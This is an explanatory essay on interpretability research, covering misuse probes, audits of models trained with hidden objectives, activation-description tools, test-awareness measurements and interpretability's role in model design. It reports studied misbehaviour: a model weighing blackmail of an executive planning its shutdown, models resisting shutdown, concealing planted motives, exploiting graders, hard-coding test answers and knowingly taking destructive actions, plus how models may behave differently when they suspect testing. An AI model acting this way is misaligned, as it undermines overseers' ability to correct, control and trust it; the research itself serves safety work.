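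A proxy task can mislead. A lie detector might get a perfect score because the models in the test write "I should lie now", but miss a model that lies without saying so. The team therefore tells researchers to keep checking whether the task still measures progress toward the goal.

The best example in the statement doesn't fully support its advice. Lindsey's project began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. By Google DeepMind's own account, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The statement attributes his team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where interesting things are easy to find. Both explanations are plausible, but they support using tasks to check results more than using tasks to choose the research.

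### The case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI responded with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. One of his two reasons is that understanding makes it easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He compares this to using a debugger. A programmer without one adds print statements and learns a little from each run, while a programmer with one can see the program's state directly and may find several wrong assumptions at once.

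Gao's second reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models. People have some idea of whether a safety method will keep working if they know why it works, but not if they only found it by trial and error.

He also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can simulate features from their descriptions, as Tigges and colleagues later did with single neurons, or switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, he writes, so researchers use weaker versions and make them harder over time.

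Gao's evidence of progress is his team's work on sparse circuits. The team trains small language models in which almost all the weights are zero, so each part has only a few connections. Gao compares the results with a well-known circuit from 2022, which explained how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. That circuit had more than 1,500 channels, spread over two dozen or more attention heads with 64 channels each, and left out the MLP layers. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one fully in a day.

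The new circuits also pass a slightly harder test. To switch off the rest of the model, Gao's team replaces its values with averages from all kinds of text. The 2022 work used averages from examples of the task alone, which can leave some information about the task in place.

The comparison favors the new work, as Gao partly concedes, because his team built its models to be readable, while the earlier researchers studied GPT-2 as it was. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao thinks the field could build an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. That is a real research plan, but it starts far behind current models. Google DeepMind's team is wary of tiny models because researchers can easily spend months on quirks that larger models don't share.

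A commenter under Gao's post doubts that anyone can fully understand an AI model, because models contain more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The commenter argues that answering only one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter also questions why the work should be called ambitious if a reasonable but uncertain answer is enough.

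Another commenter may have the best answer. Pragmatic methods often find a warning sign and then act on it, which creates an incentive for models to hide the sign, especially if developers train against it. Someone who understands the cause can fix that instead. In the shutdown case, Gemini's written reasoning revealed the explanation, so nobody needed a debugger. But Google DeepMind had no access to the Codex models' internals, so it could only speculate about why they still resisted. Developers would want a debugger for this kind of puzzle.

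### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

If the benefit of interpretability is understanding, near-term tasks may be the wrong way to judge it. Ngo made this argument again in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He wrote that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and that requiring their work to be useful within ten years might have discouraged them. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. A third commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also helped create the dangerous AI they were all worried about.

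*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), by the head of an interpretability lab, uses the story of Galileo to argue that the field should keep doing some research with no practical purpose. Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers made lenses for a practical use, spectacles. In 1609, Galileo built a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, hours before anyone could see them by eye. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

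The Galileo story supports the other side almost as well. Before Galileo looked at Jupiter, he had tested his telescope on ships, where anyone could wait and check whether it had shown them correctly, so he knew it was reliable. He also had a question that observation could help answer. A reader objected that he was trying to settle a debate about whether the Earth moves, and Bau agreed and changed a paragraph. SAEs did badly when researchers tested them on similarly checkable tasks.

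Arguments from famous discoveries are also subject to selection bias. People remember Newton's mechanics and forget the decades he spent studying alchemy with just as much curiosity. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team claims only that the field already has plenty of this work, because researchers enjoy it, so the next person to join should probably do something more practical.

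Judging the field without any outside task seems riskier. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading kinds of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them found only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. On a real model, where the true features are unknown, researchers could have measured only the 71%.

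Gao's tests are much stricter than reconstruction, and they are closer to proxy tasks than you would expect from the argument between the two camps. Google DeepMind accepts a successful prediction as a task if the result can be stated without interpretability terms. For example, "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often" qualifies, but "this feature has a causal effect and seems to represent tests" doesn't. Gao's tests could qualify if an explanation let someone predict what a model will do on an untried prompt. Until then, people outside the field have little reason to care about a better score.

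A failure on near-term tasks is strong evidence against the claim that interpretability will soon speed up AI progress, because that claim is about near-term usefulness. It can't show that understanding models will never be useful.

### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticizes the compromise between the two positions. Its author thinks research can be judged by what people learn about a model or by whether some metric improves. The paper argues that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then compete with methods that don't require it, so work that teaches people something without improving the metric gets dropped. The author would rather researchers commit to one standard.

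The example is a natural language autoencoder, which uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers admit that it can describe things that aren't in the activations, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. The author concludes that the tool fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety monitor. The first conclusion seems right, but the second depends on how often the descriptions are wrong, which a proxy task could measure.

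The objection that interpretability takes extra effort is weaker against Google DeepMind than it looks, because the team advises people to use demanding tools only when simpler ones fail. But that advice makes the team's successes harder to credit to interpretability. The shutdown case needed only reading and prompting, and the team says its current proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Its successes show that people trained as interpretability researchers can be very useful to a company, but they are weaker evidence that understanding a network's mechanisms is useful.

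Chris Potts, who helped to create AxBench, uses the word in a similarly broad sense. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the objections he hears most often. One is that networks are too complex to understand. He replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists take on harder subjects without despair. Another is that AI is engineering and doesn't need theory. He replies that structural engineers still need models of wind.

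Other critics say that interpretability has played little part in the big advances in AI. Potts replies that all major innovations came from close study of how networks behave, and that informal study of this kind is interpretability too. This defence defines interpretability too broadly. If every engineer who thinks about a strange result is doing interpretability, the field can't fail, and its success isn't evidence that SAEs or circuits are useful.

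Potts is more critical of the field on safety, where he had no success story to offer in August 2025. People noticed ChatGPT's flattery from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step involved studying circuits or features. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. An early example of that problem came a few weeks later, when Sonnet 4.5 recognised Anthropic's tests and a steering vector helped. The vector was very simple, and the people who made it didn't fully understand what was going on inside the model.

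### What each measure rewards

Researchers can also fool themselves with an average. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE in which a huge number of features each detect one particular pair of words, and a small remainder reconstructs everything else in a way nobody can read. The average feature would look wonderfully clear, although the unreadable ones would be doing nearly all the work. They recommend giving each feature a weight according to how often it is active. The other measures in use have weaknesses of their own:

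| Measure | What it rewards | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replacements that keep the model's predictions intact | Grammar and common phrases earn most of the score |
| Explained variance | Accurate reconstruction of activations | An SAE can score well and miss most of the true features |
| Average clarity of features | Features that fit a short description | Many trivial features can hide a few important unreadable ones |
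| Simulation from descriptions | Descriptions precise enough to replace real activations | Success on one neuron at a time may not add up to success on a whole model |
| Circuit faithfulness | Small circuits that work with the rest switched off | The result may hold only for the text in the test |
| Probe accuracy | Information that a classifier can find in the activations | The model may not use it, or the data may contain a giveaway such as question marks |
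| Steering score | Control that leaves answers fluent and relevant | It depends on the judge and on who chose the concepts |
| Proxy task against a baseline | Whatever does the job best | The task can drift away from the real goal, and slow work scores nothing |

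## What interpretability has done for safety work

Companies have now tried some interpretability methods on the work that proxy tasks stand in for, using models they were about to release or were already selling. A result counts for more if it would have been harder to get by talking to the model or searching its training data, and if it led somebody to act differently.

### Probes that screen real traffic

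Google DeepMind and Anthropic use probes to catch misuse of their commercial models. In 2025, ordinary probes beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at recognising harmful requests. In January 2026, each company published an account of how it made probes good enough for real traffic.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* reports that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks did badly on long prompts when trained on short ones. This may be because some probes average their scores over every token, so a hundred harmful tokens in a conversation of 100,000 barely change the average. The team got better results by training on more varied examples and using probes that pick out the highest scores.

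Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe that checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. Suppose the classifier uses 100 units of compute per exchange, the probe uses 1, and the probe sends on 2% of exchanges. Average compute per exchange falls from 100 units to 3. False alarms from the probe do little harm, because the classifier can overrule them. Anthropic reports that its whole system used 40 times less compute than running a large classifier on everything, and that it refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

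A separate model that reads only the text could do much the same job, so the main benefit of probing a model's internals is that it takes little compute. Anthropic also found that combining probes with text classifiers made the system more robust.

These probes don't explain how a model works, and they depend on examples. People can write and label thousands of harmful requests, but nobody has a large collection of real models caught pursuing hidden aims. Researchers therefore have to plant such an aim in a model to test whether their tools would find it.

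### Audits of models with planted motives

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained it on invented documents about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. The documents described a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal what it was doing. Auditors had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had been taught were errors in reward models.

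Four teams investigated the model without knowing its motive. The three that had its weights and training data found the motive, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that success depended crucially on the training data. The result is therefore weaker evidence for looking inside the model than it seems. When another Anthropic group gave the task to AI agents, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may have been little more than an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents, which anyone who has the documents can do directly.

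One model with one motive is also a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, one more effective than the other.

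An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tools, which didn't examine the target model's internals, used a helper model to write many varied prompts, then had the target continue raw text, write the user's next message or finish an answer that someone else had begun. With these tools, the success rate was between 51.6% and 58.0%.

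The five tools that used activations helped on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. Average success on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and they made the agent slightly worse on those with the stronger training against confession.

In one case an SAE clearly helped. The agent found a model's hidden bias against regulating AI in only 1 of 16 runs using chat, but in 8 with an SAE that showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It did better still with each of two tools that didn't look inside the model, finding the bias in 15 runs.

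In other cases the agent had the right evidence but did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have done more with the same tool, so these results partly measure how well Haiku 4.5 conducts an audit.

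The design also favours conversation, because most of the planted behaviours appear when someone asks about the right subject. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would be harder to catch by talking to it. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

### Putting activations into words

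An SAE gives an auditor a list of features to make sense of. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produces a few short paragraphs of English instead. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. Researchers run the original model on some text and save the activations at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
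2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives those activations in place of a word and writes a description of them, in fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and at the same time teaches the reconstructor to make better use of them.

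If describing the user as probably Russian improves the reconstruction, the activations presumably contained something associated with Russian. Reconstructions are scored so that 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

That score doesn't depend on whether the description is readable, and in some early runs the description degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read a passage. This kept the descriptions readable, but it is also part of the reason they sound like someone thinking. The researchers acknowledge that it also brought in biases they don't know about.

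The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a prompt asking for a rhyming couplet about a carrot, an NLA quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Given a passage about Korean royal records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor wants.

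Changing the model's activations gives some indirect evidence. In the couplet, the NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end on "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, though some of the lines made little sense.

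Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of NLAs on the model that Marks and colleagues built. An AI auditor with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is an advance on the earlier SAE results because the NLA's own training text didn't include the planted documents. That matters because developers may not know which documents caused a problem, and there may not be any particular documents to find.

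But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. It also had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have, because the researchers read a layer where earlier work had found a feature for biases in reward models. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. When auditors could search the documents used in the model's first stage of training, searching worked well and NLAs added nothing.

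NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took 16 high-end chips a day and a half. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating about 5 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore use NLAs to suggest an explanation, then test it in other ways.

### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a method that needs far fewer resources. It looks for words that a model is ready to output, whether or not it outputs them.

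Suppose someone slightly changes one number in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the model's final activations, both at that token and at later ones. A table called a Jacobian records how much each final number changes for a small change in each number in the middle layer. The researchers calculated this table for 1,000 ordinary prompts and averaged the results:

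**J** = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in middle-layer activations)

The averaging matters because on a single prompt, a concept's effect on the output depends on what the model happens to be doing with it. Over many prompts, what remains is the concept's general tendency to make the model say certain words, now or later. Researchers can then take any activation vector **h** from that layer and compute a score for every token in the vocabulary:

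scores = **W** × **J** × **h**

Here **W** is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activations into predictions. (The full method also rescales **J** × **h** before applying **W**.) The result is a ranked list of words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these word directions can describe.

When the researchers suppressed the J-space, a model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" from one theory of the mind, a small store of information that many brain processes can use. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

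In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test.

The researchers then removed the directions for about thirty words of the second kind. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Thirteen attempts would have been extremely unlikely if the true rate were still below 1%, so the removal almost certainly had an effect. In most of the other responses, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

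The model's outputs usually mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested, so interpretability tools weren't needed to discover that. The experiment added evidence that the suspicion was holding back some bad behaviour. A more realistic test might have shown the same thing, if anyone could write one that the model didn't recognise as a test. As with Lindsey's steering of the same model, the change might also have made the model behave worse in general.

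The J-lens also detected planted motives. On ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for the model Marks and colleagues built, and never for a comparison model without the motive. This is impressive for a tool that takes so little compute, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them in a list made up mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat".

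The researchers say that monitoring the J-space isn't enough. The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words. Well-practised behaviour may also bypass the J-space, so the lens might miss a bad habit that training had made automatic.

### Checks before release

Anthropic now analyses a model's internals as part of its pre-release checks, and reports some of the findings in system cards, the documents that describe each model's abilities and risks. Many of these findings are about whether the model recognises that it is being tested. This matters because safety tests are supposed to show how a model will behave in real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

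Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each Claude Opus 4.6 response and checked whether the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, the model recognised a test in 16% of cases where it had a chance to take destructive actions while coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations.

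These figures are hard to interpret because a response counts if even one of 50 descriptions mentions a test. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test on one token in a thousand, the method would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. If the model's suspicion showed on only one token in a hundred, the method would miss it about 60% of the time. It did miss some in the blackmail test, where the NLA found less awareness than the model expressed openly. The researchers recommend using the figures only for comparison, for instance between two tests.

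The awareness measurements are fairly reliable for comparisons. Measured awareness fell when researchers made the prompts more realistic, and rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The J-lens gave the same pattern. A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but a model might realise it was a test only when asked, or could lie.

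Later system cards report similar findings. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the conversations in Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where it had good opportunities to exploit the grading. In 6%, the model was actively exploiting the grading. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself.

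Suppressing these representations has so far had limited effects on behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that it modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. The effect on deception was slightly larger for Opus 4.7 than for earlier models, though still modest. Mowshowitz agrees that test awareness wasn't distorting the results much yet, but he expects future Opus models to recognise tests more often and mention it less. The record since then is mixed, as Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did.

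*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates test awareness. It also points out that many of the graders are from the same family as the model they judge, so they may agree because they share its assumptions. The same problem applies to the NLA figures, since one Claude model writes the descriptions and another grades them.

Internal analysis can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and according to Anthropic's card for the model, interpretability showed it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Its developers could have tried teaching it the rule if it hadn't known it, but since it knowingly broke the rule, they need to find out why the rule had so little effect on its behavior.

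However, evidence from behaviour alone led to a more important change. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited uncertainty caused by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Explaining odd behaviour

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied entirely in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When researchers changed the drink to champagne, the model still answered in Russian.

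The early mentions suggested that the model had become fixated on guessing the user's real native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data included questions that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

This is the best example so far of an internal tool helping to find a fault in a commercial model. A search for training examples where the question and answer were in different languages might also have found it. That check is obvious once somebody has thought of it, and the NLA helped prompt the idea. However, the J-lens showed no words specific to Russian before "vodka", so the two methods give different results for when the model made its guess.

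In another case it wasn't clear whether Opus 4.6 was being deceptive. Researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Someone reading the conversation would have known only that it had ignored its tool. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on that result. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A circuit trace supported the finding that it had worked out the answer in advance.

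OpenAI used SAEs to study why training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect other researchers had found. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the features active in GPT-4o before and after this kind of training. Several features that became more active seemed to represent characters, or "personas". The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

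Strengthening this feature in the original model made it misbehave, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced the misbehaviour. This suggests that the narrow training taught the model to act like the kind of character who would give bad answers, and that it then did so elsewhere.

Researchers could have reached parts of this explanation without an SAE. They had found the problem through behaviour tests, and a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some retrained reasoning models. The repair didn't need interpretability either, since further training on a few hundred good examples was enough. The SAE's distinctive contribution was an early warning, because in some mixtures of good and bad training data the toxic persona feature became more active before the behaviour tests showed any problem.

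### What the findings changed

Misuse probes have had the clearest practical effect, because companies use them when running their models. The discovery of faulty training data also concerned a real model. The findings about test awareness have changed how Anthropic tests its models, and it plans to use NLAs for this in future audits. But its accounts of NLAs and the J-lens describe no case in which either tool stopped or delayed a release. The other results came from models that researchers had altered for the purpose, and they showed what might be possible.

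| Use | Model | What it led to | How else one might have got the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse probes | Gemini and Claude in public use | Companies use them to screen traffic | A separate classifier that reads the text, at greater cost |
| Tracing replies in the wrong language | Early versions of Opus 4.6 | Researchers found faulty training data | Searching the data for mismatched languages |
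| Measuring hidden test awareness | Claude models before release | New checks in Anthropic's audits | Asking the model, or making tests more realistic |
| Finding planted motives | Models altered for experiments | Evidence about which tools work | Varied prompts, or a search of the training data |
| Explaining broad misbehaviour | GPT-4o retrained for experiments | A possible early warning | Partly from behaviour tests and written reasoning |

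### Interpretability as one layer among several

None of these tools could show that a model has no hidden aims. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that current lines of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, won't produce a highly reliable way to rule out hidden aims in superintelligent systems.

Nanda's reasons are that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to compare their results with, and that proving something is absent is much harder than finding it. The work on NLAs illustrates all three problems. Researchers could catch an invented jacket by reading the prompt, but they have no equivalent way to check a claim about the model's intentions. A description that mentions no bad intention may also have left one out.

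He doesn't conclude that companies should rely on behavioural tests instead, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around those too. But he thinks people often came to see interpretability as the one true path because they held these flawed tests to a stricter standard than interpretability itself. He recommends building several imperfect defences that can support each other, including interpretability, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and honeypots, which are staged situations where a model has a chance to misbehave.

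An extra safety check helps more if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose that one monitor reads a model's text and misses 10% of its harmful plans, and another reads its activations and also misses 10%. Together they miss only 1% of the plans if their failures are unrelated, but still 10% if they both miss the same ones. Interpretability is therefore most useful where the other methods are weakest, such as when a model detects that it is being tested but its output doesn't mention it.

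A commenter on Nanda's post objects that finding deceptive AI isn't the only goal. A company might also need to convince other people that its model is deceptive, or to get useful work safely from a model it already knows is scheming. The commenter thinks interpretability wouldn't obviously help much with either, which makes it less attractive to research. The point about convincing people is good, though an internal clue can lead to evidence that others will accept. A description mentioning Russian wouldn't have persuaded a sceptic that something was wrong with Opus 4.6's training, but the faulty data could.

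Another commenter doubts that even a 99.999% reliable detector would be a good outcome, because people would hand part of their oversight to it, which could cause other failures. That is a reason to be careful about how much authority to give it, but a weaker reason not to build it, since companies already delegate much of their monitoring to AI.

A third reply is to use interpretability to check whether a model's written reasoning matches what it is doing, and to look for secret communication between models. The evidence supports this more than it supports the hope of a complete lie detector. In the rigged calculator case, the researchers had a specific question about one conversation and could check part of the answer with a second method.

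Nanda's preferences have moved in this practical direction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, which he said are really simple and really boring but actually work. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* reports that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but that he doesn't think anything else can either.

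## What interpretability has done for model capability

Knowing what goes on inside a model could also help people build a better one. The most common example in arguments about this is H3, a 2022 design that replaces most of a transformer's attention layers with layers that need less compute. Its designers drew on Anthropic's research into how transformers copy text. But designers can cite interpretability research without having needed it, so judging a case like this requires knowing what researchers learned about a model's internals, what they built from it, how much it helped, and whether someone would have built it anyway.

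### How a transformer copies text

Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as in the Aunt Sally example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two attention heads in different layers do this together. The first head adds information about the previous token to every position, so the activations at "Sally" record that "Aunt" came just before. When "Aunt" appears again, the second head uses that record to attend to "Sally" and raises its probability as the next token. A model with only one layer can't do this, because the second head needs the output of the first.

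The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore looked for induction heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens, repeated once, and checking which heads attended to the right earlier token and copied it.

The researchers studied induction heads because of in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the in-context learning appeared at the same time. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced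 in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but their evidence there was mostly correlational. Sceptics at Redwood Research later argued that real induction heads may also do much more than strict induction. These doubts matter a lot to someone trying to explain a transformer, but less to someone designing a replacement, who mainly needs to know that recalling earlier text is important and to have a quick test of whether a model can do it.

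### From induction heads to H3

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model (SSM) avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. In its simplest form, it updates the summary *h* with each new token *x* and computes its output *y* from the result:

*h*ₜ = **A** *h*ₜ₋₁ + **B** *x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = **C** *h*ₜ

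This takes much less computation on long texts, but in 2022 SSMs were clearly worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two toy tasks to find out why. In the induction head task, a special marker appears twice in a string of tokens, and the model must recall what followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then a single key, "a", and must answer "2".

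Small models with attention scored 100% on both tasks. The better of two existing SSMs scored 35.6% on the first and 86.0% on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs lacked the ability to remember the token that came after a particular event and to compare tokens across a sequence. H3 can do both. One SSM keeps the last few tokens available, a multiplication checks whether the previous token was the key, and a second SSM stores the value that followed it. H3 scored 100% on the first task and 99.8% on the second.

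They then trained models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Attention layers (of 12) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| S4D, an existing SSM | 0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, an existing SSM | 0 | 24.0 |
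| H3 | 0 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 12 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces hybrid | 2 | 19.8 |
| H3 hybrid | 2 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the better existing SSM and the transformer, which is good evidence that the toy tasks had exposed a real weakness. But H3 beat the transformer only after its designers put two attention layers back, and the older SSM did almost as well with the same change. In the hybrids, the part of H3's design that came from studying recall improved perplexity by 0.2 points. Two attention layers presumably supply most of the recall a model needs, whatever the other layers are.

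Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. Scaling the hybrids depended on FlashConv, a method unrelated to induction heads that runs SSMs faster on graphics chips. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, describes FlashConv as a direct predecessor of the specialised code that later SSMs use.

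### Hyena and Mamba

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), who built the next design, Hyena, credit interpretability more openly. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, they write that they based their test tasks on mechanistic interpretability. They extended H3's tasks to see how quickly different designs failed as the vocabulary and the sequences grew. Hyena alternates between mixing information from the whole text and multiplying the result by values computed from the input. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version of attention.

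Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, found a more basic problem with earlier SSMs. In the equations above, **A**, **B** and **C** are the same for every token, so the model treats a name it will need later the same way as the filler around it. The selective copying task reveals this problem because the tokens to remember are placed at random among irrelevant ones. Gu and Dao let each token determine how strongly it changes the summary. With the rest of the model unchanged, accuracy on selective copying rose from 18.3% to 97.0%. H3 scored 57.0%, so its multiplications had not solved the problem.

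A two-layer Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved a version of the induction head task perfectly on sequences of over a million. Gu and Dao's largest language model, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense tests. Pythia models trained on the same data scored 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

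The result on million-token sequences is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model has to store only one short pattern. An SSM's summary of earlier tokens has a fixed size, so it can't reproduce an arbitrarily long passage word for word. A transformer avoids this problem by keeping information about every earlier token, which takes more memory and computation.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

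Sceptics in the AI safety community think interpretability deserves little of the credit for these designs because researchers were already using similar toy tasks, and the record supports this view. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) traces associative recall to work on recurrent neural networks in 2014, three years before the transformer. Fu and colleagues themselves cite a 2016 paper for the task. Selective copying is a variation on an older test of memory in recurrent networks. Gu and Dao also did not need the methods for finding induction heads inside a trained transformer, because they only had to measure whether their own model gave the right answer.

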